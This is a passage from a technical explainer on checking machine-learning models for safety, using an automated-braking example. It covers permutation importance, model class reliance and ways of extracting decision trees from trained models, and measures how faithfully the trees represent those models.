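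In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) show that shuffling the prediction errors can still produce impossible inputs. When they used two features that range from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.95, some of the new values fell outside that range. They instead convert each feature to a normal distribution according to the rank of its values, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert the results back, which keeps the new values within the observed range. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the original ones if the converted features are jointly normal. Real sensors may not meet this condition. For example, a radar may usually agree with the lidar but occasionally lose its target. Those occasions matter most for safety, and they prevent the converted features from being jointly normal.

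For random forests, Strobl and colleagues use the thresholds in each tree to divide the cases into a grid, and shuffle the feature only within each cell. In their simulation, this gave the two strong correlated features about the same scores as their independent counterparts. The scores of features 3 and 4 fell but were still too high. When they applied the method to 310 amino acid sequences with 104 features, one feature rose from 11th place to 7th, overtaking two that were correlated with influential features.

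The user also has to choose which other features to condition on. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) explains that changing the threshold for this choice moves the result closer to or further from ordinary permutation importance. Two engineers can therefore report different conditional scores for the same model, so they should state their settings.

Recent results are mixed. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that with many features, the groups have to be wide to contain enough cases, so shuffling within them can still cause substantial extrapolation. It also warns that conditional scores can greatly understate the importance of highly correlated features, as in the lidar example. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) offers some reassurance about ordinary shuffling, because several standard types of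 model in its simulations relied less on an irrelevant correlated feature as the sample grew. It still recommends conditional sampling for real data. Foote and Krizanc report that the conditional method for forests works well up to about 500 cases but requires too much computation to be practical for large samples.

### Grouping features and retraining without them

Shuffling the lidar and radar readings as a pair avoids creating disagreement between them and does not require estimating plausible values. The pair's importance score is 2 for all three linear models, so each depends on range to the same degree. The score does not show how this dependence is divided between the sensors, so an engineer studying sensor failures also needs the individual scores. The shuffled pair can still be inconsistent with features outside the group.

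Another option is to train a new model without the feature and measure how much the error grows. If the developers retrain the first linear model without the lidar, the new model will use the radar and predict about equally well, so the lidar's importance by this measure is close to zero. Hooker and colleagues prove that, for squared error and the best possible predictor, retraining and conditional importance estimate the same quantity. In their bicycle hire data, which has 14 features, temperature appeared important when they shuffled it in a trained forest but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest on the shuffled column. The likely reason is that other features, such as the season, supply much of the same information.

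Retraining helps designers decide whether a car needs a lidar for accuracy in normal operation, but it is weak evidence about a model ready for approval. Fisher and colleagues point out that the result compares two models and does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. The first linear model fails without its lidar, even though a retrained model would perform well.

Retraining can also produce false alarms. Hooker and colleagues added noise features that were correlated with real ones but added no information about the outcome. They shuffled the noise features, retrained the model and tested whether the error had grown. The test should have flagged the noise in 5% of runs, but in many settings it flagged the noise much more often, especially when there were many noise features. When they redrew the noise conditionally instead of shuffling it, then retrained, the rate returned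 to about 5%. They regard this combination as the best standard for measuring importance, although it requires the most computation.

| Method | Question it answers | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one feature | How much worse does this model become if the reading is unrelated to the situation? | Model runs only |
| Conditional importance | How much does this model use information that no other feature supplies? | An estimate of which values are plausible |
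| Shuffle a group | How much does this model depend on the group as a whole? | Model runs, and a choice of groups |
| Remove a feature and retrain | How much accuracy would a new model lose without the feature? | One training run per feature |

### Rare hazards almost disappear in the average

Suppose the engineers revise the requirement so that the car must brake earlier on ice, and the developers train a new model to meet it. Only 10 of the 10,000 test cases, or 0.1%, have the ice flag set. Shuffling will almost certainly move all ten flags to dry cases, which changes the inputs of 20 cases and leaves the other 9,980 the same. The model's output can change only in those 20 cases, so its accuracy can fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, even if every error on ice would be fatal.

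If the flag is 1 in a fraction p of cases, shuffling changes its value in about 2p(1 − p) of all cases. This is 50% for a flag that is set half the time and 0.2% for the ice flag. The flag's variance, p(1 − p), also appears in a formula that Fisher and colleagues derive for the importance of any feature with two values.

A permutation importance score cannot support the claim that a feature is unimportant if the highest possible score for that feature is below the team's limit. Suppose the limit is 0.01. The highest possible score for the ice flag is below that, so every possible model passes, including one that never brakes when the flag is 1. Engineers should therefore calculate the highest possible score before they look at the real one.

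One remedy is to compute the score on test cases chosen for the hazard. The set must include both icy and dry cases, because if every case is icy, shuffling the flag changes nothing and every model scores zero. The engineer could collect 500 icy and 500 dry cases, all at distances where ice changes the right answer. Shuffling then changes the flag in about half of the cases, and a model that uses the flag correctly scores about 0.5. The engineer can also switch the flag from 1 to 0 in each icy case and count how many decisions change. Scores from such a set do not apply to ordinary driving. They can also understate the importance of other features, since range and speed vary less if every case is a near-collision.

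Another remedy is to weight each error by its severity. Suppose a missed obstacle has a weight of 1,000 and a needless stop has a weight of 1. If the model was right in all 20 changed cases before the shuffle and wrong after it, the shuffle has caused ten errors of each kind. The importance of the flag is then (10 × 1,000 + 10 × 1)/10,000, or about 1.0, compared with 0.002 without weights.

The flag may still rank last, because shuffling the closing speed also causes missed obstacles, so the weights increase the closing speed's score too. The flag moves up the ranking only if missing an obstacle on ice has a higher weight than missing one on a dry road, perhaps because the car hits it at a higher speed. Weighting also adds no evidence, so the score still depends on ten icy cases, with a rough 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.6. The team should record the weights and the expected ranking before it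 computes any scores.

### A high score does not mean a correct effect

Permutation importance measures the size of an effect but not its direction. The linear formula squares the weight, so its sign disappears. In the table, lidar in the first model and radar in the third both score 2. A longer lidar reading correctly increases the first model's range estimate, but a longer radar reading decreases the third's. A feature used in the wrong direction can have a negative score, but radar doesn't here because the lidar's weight of 2 compensates for the mistake as long as both sensors work.

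Permutation importance also adds up effects in opposite directions that would cancel in an average. Fisher and colleagues show that, for the best possible predictor of an outcome, the importance of a two-valued feature grows with the size of its average effect and with the variation in that effect between cases. A drug that helps half of patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, but a model still needs data on who received it to predict their recovery. An ice flag could likewise have high importance if it made a car brake earlier at high speed and later at low speed.

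An engineer also can't tell from a high score that a threshold is wrong, as the original braking model's 1.8 seconds was. To find such an error, the engineer can change a feature step by step and record the output. For example, at a closing speed of 20 metres per second on a dry road, the engineer lowers both range readings together from 100 metres to 10 in steps of 1 metre, which takes 91 queries. The model should start to brake just below 40 metres but starts only below 36.

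Hooker and colleagues discuss two standard plots of this kind. An individual conditional expectation plot draws one line for each case, showing how the prediction changes with one feature, and a partial dependence plot shows the average of these lines. Both can extrapolate, as permutation importance does. In their simulations with correlated features, the lines for neural networks differed considerably from the true relationship outside the range of plausible inputs. They suggest marking the plausible part of each line. They warn against averaging only those parts, because the average could attribute the effect of one feature to another.

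### Equally accurate models can rely on different features

The three linear models show that accurate models can use different features. Fisher and colleagues define model class reliance to measure how much models' reliance on a feature can vary. The user chooses a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value of a feature's permutation importance among all models in the class whose loss exceeds the reference model's by no more than the tolerance.

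A linear model that gives lidar a weight of w and the other sensor a weight of 1 − w has a mean squared error of 0.001 × (w² + (1 − w)²). If the engineer accepts errors up to 0.005, w can be anything from −1 to 2. The importance of lidar is about 2w², so it can be anywhere from 0 to 8. An engineer can therefore infer almost nothing about a model's reliance on lidar from its accuracy alone.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They could not examine COMPAS itself, but they had its scores for 3,373 defendants in Florida. They used flexible regression models to predict these scores from age, criminal record, type of charge, race and sex, and accepted any model with a loss up to about 10% above the reference model's. They express importance as a ratio:

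| Features shuffled together | Reference model | Range over accepted models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Every accepted model relied more on the second group than any accepted model did on race and sex. Applying this to COMPAS requires assuming that at least one accepted model relies on each group as much as COMPAS does. The range can help when a supplier refuses access to a model but its past outputs are available. If the engineer can query the model, the model's own score is better evidence, because the range does not show where the model falls within it.

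The range also indicates whether an importance result is likely to hold after retraining. If its lower end is high, every accurate model in the class relies heavily on the feature. If the range is wide, an update could change the model's reliance on the feature without changing its accuracy, so the engineer has to recompute the scores after each update.

Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear and kernel models but describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. A partial substitute is to train several networks with different random starting values and compare the scores of those that are accurate enough. If the lidar scores on a fixed test set run from 0.1 to 0.6, the full range on that set is at least that wide and may be much wider. Developers can also use the comparison to choose which model to deploy. Among the linear models above, the one with equal weights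 would be the safest because it has the smallest error and depends least on any single sensor.

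## Extracting a decision tree from a trained model

Unlike permutation importance scores, an extracted decision tree gives the engineer thresholds to compare with the requirement. Extraction methods differ mainly in how they choose the inputs used to train the tree to imitate the original model.

### Fitting an ordinary tree to the model's outputs

The simplest procedure is to train an ordinary decision tree on inputs labelled with the original model's outputs. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, considers this sufficient for many practical purposes. Hall warns that there are few theoretical guarantees that the tree represents the model, so the engineer should always report how far the two differ.

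The usual training algorithm is CART, short for classification and regression trees. It looks for tests that divide the cases into groups with uniform outputs, and often measures uniformity by the Gini impurity:

Impurity = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of cases in the group with output k. The impurity is 0 if all outputs are the same and 0.5 if the group is split evenly between two outputs. For each feature, CART tries a threshold midway between each pair of neighbouring values. It keeps the test that produces the two groups with the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size.

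The six braking cases from the earlier table are enough to show this. The model brakes at 21 metres and 15 metres per second, and at 48 metres and 30 metres per second. It does not brake at 30 metres and 10, 38 and 20, 60 and 25, or 84 and 35. The label at 38 metres and 20 metres per second is the model's wrong answer, "no brake". The six cases together have an impurity of 1 − (1/3)² − (2/3)² = 0.44. These are the possible tests on lidar range:

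| Threshold (m) | Cases at or below it | Cases above it | Weighted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.5 | 1 brake | 1 brake, 4 no brake | 0.27 |
| 34 | 1 brake, 1 no brake | 1 brake, 3 no brake | 0.42 |
| 43 | 1 brake, 2 no brake | 1 brake, 2 no brake | 0.44 |
| 54 | 2 brake, 2 no brake | 2 no brake | 0.33 |
| 72 | 2 brake, 3 no brake | 1 no brake | 0.40 |

The best threshold on closing speed gives 0.40, so the tree's first test is "lidar range at most 25.5 metres", and the single case below that becomes a leaf marked "brake". For the other five cases, the best test is "closing speed at most 27.5 metres per second", which produces a leaf with three "no brake" cases. Either a range threshold of 66 metres or a speed threshold of 32.5 metres per second separates the remaining two cases, at 48 and 84 metres.

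Either choice produces a tree that agrees with the model on all six cases. But at a distance of 30 metres and a speed of 40 metres per second, when the car is less than a second from a collision, the original model brakes and the tree with the speed threshold does not.

### Why the lower splits need new data

Every split divides the cases, so the tests near the bottom of a tree depend on very few of them. If 10,000 cases spread evenly through a tree, about 10 remain in each group after ten levels of tests. In an ordinary learning problem, adding cases would require more correct answers. When extracting a tree, the engineer can invent an input and run the original model on it, which takes only computing time. In the braking tree, one such query settles the tie between speed and range. The model brakes at 50 metres and 36 metres per second, so a range threshold of 67 metres separates the three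 cases, while no single speed threshold does.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built the Trepan algorithm around such queries in 1996. It works as follows:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record its outputs. Start with a tree that consists of one leaf.
2. For each leaf that is still open, estimate its reach, which is the share of all inputs that arrive there, and the tree's fidelity on those inputs. Choose the leaf with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity).
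3. Generate new inputs that satisfy every test on the route to that leaf, until there are at least 1,000 cases, and label them with the network's outputs.
4. Find the best single test, and then try to improve it by adding conditions.
5. Query the network further for each new leaf, and close the leaf if nearly all its inputs produce the same output.
6. Return to step 2 until no leaf is open or the tree has 15 tests.

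Under the rule in step 2, Trepan first splits the leaf where the tree and the model disagree on the most inputs. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 0.98, scores 0.008. A leaf that 5% reach, with a fidelity of 0.70, scores 0.015, so Trepan splits it first. The rule gives rare hazards low priority. If 0.1% of inputs have the ice flag set, a leaf for icy roads cannot score above 0.001, even if the tree disagrees with the model on all of them, and Trepan may reach its size limit before it splits that leaf.

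Step 4 can produce tests of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", for example at least two of "lidar range below 40 metres", "radar range below 40 metres" and "closing speed above 20 metres per second". These tests make the tree more compact, but its leaves are no longer simple boxes, so checking a leaf against a requirement means checking several combinations of conditions.

The rule for closing a leaf also matters for safety. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik closed a leaf once they were 95% confident that at least 95% of its inputs had the same output. By an exact binomial calculation, 59 identical outputs in a row are enough to meet this criterion. A leaf marked "brake" could therefore contain a region with up to 5% of its inputs where the network does not brake.

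Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four problems and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned trees directly from the correct answers:

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Tests in tree (C4.5, Trepan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5, 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2, 9.2 |
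| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0, 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1, 11.2 |

The Trepan trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four problems and had fewer tests, although each test could contain several conditions. On the promoter data, the tree gave the correct answer more often than it agreed with the network. Since there are only two classes, the figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong in about 6% of cases. This helps the tree's accuracy, but an engineer who reads the tree to verify the network will not see those errors.

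### Sampling inputs inside each node

Trepan generates inputs by drawing each feature's value separately, according to how often that value occurs in the training data. These inputs satisfy the tests on the path to the leaf but otherwise don't preserve the correlations between features, so, like shuffled inputs, they can combine values that are unlikely to occur together in real data.

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) keep some of the correlation between features by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the training inputs, so that each component describes one cluster of cases. Their algorithm then grows the tree much as CART does, but for every split it draws a fresh sample from the mixture, restricted to the inputs that reach that node.

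Restricting the distribution to inputs that reach a given node is exact and takes little computation. Suppose closing speeds follow a mixture of two normal distributions, a town component with a mean of 12 metres per second and a standard deviation of 3, and a motorway component with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 4. A node requires speeds above 27.5. About 73% of the motorway component lies above that limit and almost none of the town component does, so the algorithm draws nearly every input from the part of the motorway component above 27.5. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs that don't reach the node. If 1 input in 1,000 reaches it, collecting 1,000 inputs takes about a million draws.

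Features are independent within a component, so if a component's ranges have a standard deviation of 10 metres, its radar and lidar readings will typically differ by more than 10 metres. The mixture therefore needs many narrow components to reproduce the close agreement between two healthy sensors.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the one that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited data. That tree has a fixed size, so it may still disagree with the original model. The proof assumes that no two tests are ever exactly tied for best. When both sensors work, tests on radar and lidar range are nearly tied, and it can take very many samples to determine which is better.

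On all twelve benchmark problems, which included forests, neural networks and control policies, the new trees imitated the original models better than CART trees did. The gains were often small. Fidelity, measured by the F1 score, rose from 0.945 to 0.957 for a forest trained on breast cancer data and from 0.818 to 0.900 for one trained on prostate cancer data. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

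### The diabetes and cart-pole trees

The main case study was a random forest trained on 404 patients to predict diabetes risk from 384 features, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and age. A balanced tree with 31 nodes would base each of its lowest splits on about 50 patients, which is little evidence for choosing between 384 features. The new algorithm used 1,000 generated inputs instead, and its trees had higher fidelity than CART and born-again trees at every size tested. They were also more stable. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees with 20,000 samples per split, an average of 67% of corresponding nodes were identical between two trees, compared with 25% for born-again trees.

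In one branch, the tree unexpectedly predicted low risk for patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they had one of several unrelated diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently and might have received advice on preventing diabetes. The data supported this explanation, as patients in that group with no previous visit had a higher risk than patients with one. A clinic that relied on the forest might withdraw preventive care from people who still needed it.

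The researchers confirmed that the effect was present in the forest as well as the tree. An importance ranking had missed it because none of the features in that branch was among the top 40. Abdominal pain, for example, correlated slightly positively with high risk across all patients but negatively within the subgroup. This is strong evidence that a tree can expose a local pattern that is hidden in an average, although the forest predicted poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24.

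In the user study, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about the tree and about a rule list, which is a sequence of if-then rules. In one question, they had to identify which part of the model applied to a group of patients, and 91% answered correctly for the tree and 65% for the rule list. Overall accuracy on the diabetes questions was also higher for the tree (p = 0.02). The study shows that technically trained people can follow a 31-node tree, but it did not test whether they could find a fault that nobody had pointed out.

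The other case study was cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The original model was a policy, meaning it chose an action at every step. The right action should not depend on the cart's position on its track, but the extracted tree tested it. The simulation always started from similar positions, so position was correlated with speed and the policy could use one in place of the other. This is a shortcut, a pattern that works in the test data but may fail in the operating domain.

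An earlier workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* by Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), compared two 31-node trees as replacements for a cart-pole policy. The CART tree chose the same action as the policy in 83.8% of test states, and the tree from the new algorithm in 86.8%. When each tree controlled the cart, the new one earned a reward of 190.0 out of 200 and the CART tree earned 35.6. Trees that differ by three percentage points in fidelity can therefore perform very differently as controllers, depending on where they disagree with the policy.

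### Extracting a tree from a policy

Extracting a tree from a policy is harder because each action affects the next input. If the tree makes a small mistake, the cart may enter a state that the original policy never visited, for which the tree has no training data. The tree is then more likely to make further mistakes.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER. It runs in rounds:

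1. Let the original policy control the system, and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Draw a training sample from the recorded states, favouring those where a wrong action costs most, and fit a tree with CART.
3. Let the tree control the system. Record the states it visits, but label them with the actions that the original policy would have taken.
4. Add these states to the collection and return to step 2.
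5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best in cross-validation.

To calculate the cost of a wrong action, VIPER uses estimates of future reward. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward expected if the system takes action a in state s and then follows the original policy. Let V(s) be the reward expected if it follows the original policy from the start. The weight of a state is the loss from the worst possible action:

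w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose that a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of 1,000. On an empty road, the worst action is a needless stop, so the state's weight is 1. When the vehicle is 30 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second, failing to brake may cause a collision, so the weight is about 1,000, and this state counts as much as 1,000 empty-road states.

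An artificial example from the paper shows why agreement with the best policy is a poor target on its own. The system moves along a corridor and can leave through a side exit for the full reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the exit, so it misses the exit and gets no reward. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but gets nearly the full reward at the far end. VIPER's weighting gives the decision at the side exit more influence on the extracted tree.

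The weights depend on the original policy's estimates. If the policy underestimates a hazard, VIPER will collect little evidence about it. For policies that output only action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability as Q. The weight then measures how much more likely the policy is to choose one action than another, which may not match how dangerous the wrong choice would be. Bastani and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for the general method behind VIPER, but the guarantee requires a type of loss function that decision trees don't have, so VIPER itself is a heuristic.

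VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger, the method it extends. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play the video game Pong perfectly, while DAgger needed 7,967. For cart-pole, a VIPER tree with a single test and two leaves earned the full reward.

The point of the smaller trees was to prove things about them. A 2026 survey, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, still describes the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies as a major barrier to deployment. Bastani and colleagues obtained these results:

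- In a simplified version of Pong, they tried to prove that a 31-node tree never misses the ball. The solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which it does. After they either added one test to the tree or lengthened the paddle slightly, the proof succeeded in under 5 seconds.
- For cart-pole, they proved that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps, using a linear approximation of the physics.
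- Neither the cart-pole network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, meaning that the system did not settle at its target state. They extracted another tree from a conventional controller and proved that it was stable close to the balanced position, again using approximate physics.
- In full Pong, they calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed, for five game states. Each calculation took less than 3 seconds. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states, for a comparable network, and ran out of time on the fifth after an hour.

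These results all apply to the trees, which the researchers propose to use as the controllers. The original Pong network did not miss the ball from the position where the tree missed it, so a fault in an extracted tree may come from the extraction. The researchers could not rule out that the network failed from other positions.

### Converting a network exactly

An engineer with access to a network's parameters can extract a tree that matches the network exactly. Most modern networks use ReLU neurons or close variants. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any given pattern of positive and zero neurons, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. An equivalent tree therefore tests the neurons one at a time, and each leaf contains the linear formula for one pattern.

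*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny controller and a tree that matches it for every possible input. The controller has one hidden neuron that outputs max(0, x), where x is one of the inputs. Its three actions have scores of 0.001, 0 and the neuron's output, and it takes the action with the highest score. The tree first tests whether x is positive. If it isn't, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the controller takes action 1. If x is positive, the tree tests whether it is greater than 0.001, and selects action 3 if it is and action 1 if it isn't.

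The tests in the exact tree usually combine several features. A network could represent the braking rule with one neuron that computes 1.8 × closing speed − lidar range, and brake when the result is positive. The exact tree needs only one test for this rule, while an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time and needs many tests to approximate the same diagonal boundary. With dozens of neurons, each test in the exact tree uses a weighted sum of every feature, and the tree is as hard to read as the network.

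The tree can also become very large, because each neuron can double the number of branches. A network with n neurons can produce 2ⁿ leaves, so one with 96 hidden neurons could have about 8 × 10²⁸. Many of these branches are impossible because no input satisfies all the tests leading to them. Chang and colleagues check each branch with linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, and build only those that some input can reach.

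They prove an upper bound on the size of the resulting tree. The bound grows as a power of the layer width, and the exponent depends on the number of features. For a model with four features, doubling the width of a single hidden layer multiplies the bound by 2⁴, or 16. With the Airbus network's 22 features, the same doubling would multiply the bound by about 4 million. The experiments used small controllers with two or four inputs, and every conversion took less than a minute. Verification was up to 21 times faster with the trees than with the networks for the two-input problem, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole.

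*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) reduces the size further with an algorithm called RENTT. It builds only the branches that inputs in a given dataset use, so the tree can't have more leaves than the dataset has inputs. In tests on three small datasets, the running time grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier exact method. By extrapolation, converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes but require 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

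However, a RENTT tree is exact only for patterns of neurons that occurred in the dataset. A new input can produce a pattern for which the tree has no branch, and a verifier should worry most about such inputs. Unlike Chang and colleagues' tree, a RENTT tree therefore can't support a claim about all inputs. A missing branch can still be useful, because it indicates that the network is using a linear formula that it didn't use for any input in the dataset. Monke and colleagues also suggest counting the inputs in each region to find regions with little training data.

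### Comparing importance scores with the exact tree

Since the exact trees are too complex to read, Monke and colleagues summarise them as importance scores. Each leaf's formula gives every feature a weight, which they call the feature's effect. The feature's contribution is this weight multiplied by the feature's value. They average the size of the contributions within each region and then across regions, and treat the result as the ground truth for judging other methods. They did not test permutation importance, but they did test LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, which explain individual outputs, and Shapley Effects and SAGE, which score features for the whole model.

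The scores for individual outputs differed from RENTT's by 150% to more than 10,000%, partly because SHAP and BreakDown measure contributions from the model's average output, while RENTT measures them from the constant in the linear formula. For a network trained on the function |x|, correcting for this made the scores agree.

The whole-model scores also depend on the definition of importance. One network learned the function 4*a* + *b* + 0.001*c*. RENTT assigned *a* an effect of 4, as expected. Shapley Effects scored *a* at 0.057 and *b* at 0.0034, a ratio of about 17. The ratio should be about 16, because Shapley Effects measure how much a feature makes the output vary, and variance grows with the square of the weight. Monke and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method misrepresents the relationship. By the formula for linear models given earlier, permutation importance with squared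 error would also give a ratio of 16 if *a* and *b* vary equally. Neither score is wrong, but an engineer who reads them as weights will overestimate the weight of *a* relative to *b*.

Disagreements about the order of the features are harder to dismiss. The two whole-model methods ranked features similarly to RENTT on five of eight datasets. On the other three, agreement was weak, absent or, for the largest network, negative. RENTT's averaging may contribute to the disagreement, because it gives a region with one input as much weight as a region with thousands. Even though an exact tree removes doubt about what the network computes, someone still has to choose how to summarise the tree.

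Monke and colleagues also applied each method to a network and to its equivalent tree. Two models with the same outputs should receive the same scores, but for classifiers, the scores from the methods for individual outputs often differed by more than 200%. They attribute these differences to the methods. Another possible cause is that the tree may lack the right branch for the artificial inputs these methods generate.

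### What the engineer must record

Two competent engineers can extract quite different trees from the same model, so the record has to include the choices that shaped the tree, starting with the distribution of inputs. In recorded drives, the radar and lidar readings almost coincide, so a tree may test radar range even though the braking model ignores it. An engineer could then wrongly conclude that the car can cope with a lidar failure. If the engineer samples the two readings independently, only lidar range predicts the output and the tree will use it, but some of its splits will deal with inputs that healthy sensors never produce. Permutation importance can help check the tree, because a feature that scores exactly 0 on independently shuffled readings should not appear in it.

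A tree's depth limits how closely it can follow the model. For closing speeds up to 40 metres per second, a tree of depth 3 can divide the speeds into four bands and use one range threshold in each. The 1.8-second boundary rises by 18 metres across each band, so even the best threshold is up to 9 metres off. Getting within 1 metre takes 36 bands and about 72 leaves, which requires a depth of at least 7. An engineer who finds a suspicious threshold should check whether this error could explain it before blaming the model.

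The engineer can also train the tree on features that aren't inputs to the model. If the engineer adds range divided by speed, one test at 1.8 seconds reproduces the braking model exactly and makes its fault obvious. But a tree trained without the ice flag can't show that the model uses it, so the engineer should include every feature that the model is supposed to ignore.

The stopping rule determines which disagreements between the tree and the model remain within the leaves. The record should give the maximum number of nodes, the number of inputs sampled for each split, and the agreement required to close a leaf. If the rule favours common inputs, as Trepan's does, the engineer can extract a separate tree for each hazard. For example, setting the ice flag to 1 in every sampled input makes all the allowed nodes available for icy roads, rather than only those left after the tree has covered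 dry roads.

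## Measuring how well the tree represents the model

Before drawing conclusions from an extracted tree, the engineer has to find out how often it disagrees with the original model, and on which inputs.

### Fidelity for decisions and for numbers

For a model that outputs a decision, fidelity is the probability that the tree T and the original model f give the same output on an input x from a stated distribution D:

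Fidelity = P(T(x) = f(x)), with x drawn from D

The disagreement rate ε is one minus this probability. To estimate it, the engineer draws fresh inputs from D, runs the tree and the model on them, and counts the disagreements. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the probability of agreement from the share of agreement on a fixed set of examples. The tree for the six braking cases shows why this difference matters. It matched the model on all six but still failed to brake when a collision was less than a second away.

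If the model outputs a number, the tree will almost never match it exactly, so the engineer measures the distance between them. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) uses the average squared difference between two models' probabilities. It applies this to explanations of single inputs, but the formula also works for a whole-model tree if D covers the operating domain. A common alternative that doesn't depend on units is R²:

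R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − T(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the model's average output, so an R² of 0 means that the tree does no better than predicting f̄ every time.

The two kinds of measure can lead to different conclusions. If the model puts the probability that the car should brake at 0.51 and the tree puts it at 0.49, their probabilities are nearly equal but their decisions are opposite. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.51, the decisions match, but the tree doesn't reflect how confident the model is. The engineer should compare whichever output the rest of the car uses, the decision or the probability.

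Fidelity measures how often the tree agrees with the model, while accuracy measures how often the tree is correct. If the tree and the model disagree on a fraction ε of inputs, their error rates differ by at most ε, because one can be right where the other is wrong only on inputs where they disagree. For example, if the model is wrong on 3% of inputs and ε is 2%, the tree is wrong on between 1% and 5%. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses this idea to derive high-probability bounds on the gap between two models' losses from their disagreement in a sample.

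A tree can closely match an inaccurate model. On the prostate cancer data, Bastani and colleagues' random forest had an F1 score of only 0.749 against the true answers, while the tree scored 0.900 against the forest. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that simple models with high fidelity to a neural network could still lose the network's predictive advantage over simpler models. In several cases, these imitations predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data. A verifier doesn't need an accurate tree, but this result suggests that a small disagreement between the simple model and the network can contain much of what the network learned beyond the obvious pattern.

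### A staircase with 98.1% fidelity

A version of the braking example with a single range sensor allows an exact calculation. Range is uniform between 0 and 100 metres, and closing speed is uniform between 0 and 30 metres per second. The original model follows the 2-second rule, so it brakes exactly when the range is less than twice the speed. On a plot of range against speed, the inputs that make it brake form a triangle covering 30% of the area.

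The extracted tree divides the speeds into eight equal bands. In each band it has one range threshold, at the height of the diagonal boundary in the middle of the band. The diagonal rises by 7.5 metres across a band, so the threshold is up to 3.75 metres too low or too high. The disagreements in each band form two triangles, each 1.875 metres per second wide and 3.75 metres high. The 16 triangles have a total area of 56.25, out of 3,000 for the whole plot, which gives an ε of 1.9%. With k bands, the same calculation gives:

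ε = 0.15/k

The tree's fidelity is therefore 98.1%. In half of the disagreements, or 0.94% of all inputs, the model brakes and the tree does not. Since the model brakes on 30% of inputs, the tree misses about 3% of the cases in which the model brakes. Every disagreement is within 3.75 metres of the boundary, and fidelity inside that strip is only 75%.

| Speed bands | Leaves | Depth | Fidelity | Required brakes missed | Largest range error |
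|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 92.5% | 12.5% | 15 m |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 96.3% | 6.3% | 7.5 m |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 98.1% | 3.1% | 3.8 m |
| 16 | 32 | 5 | 99.1% | 1.6% | 1.9 m |
| 150 | 300 | 9 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.2 m |

The tree's fidelity depends on the data used to measure it. Suppose that 90% of the inputs in recorded drives have ranges above 60 metres, where neither the model nor the tree ever brakes, and that the rest are spread evenly below 60 metres. On these recordings, the eight-band tree has a fidelity of 99.7%, but a tree with a single leaf marked "do not brake" already has a fidelity of 95%. An engineer should therefore always compare a tree's fidelity with that of this trivial baseline.

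The F1 score is harder to inflate in this way, because it leaves out the inputs on which neither model brakes:

F1 = 2 × (both brake) / (2 × (both brake) + (only one brakes))

The eight-band tree has an F1 score of 0.97 on both distributions, and the single leaf has a score of 0.

### A fault that the majority vote erases

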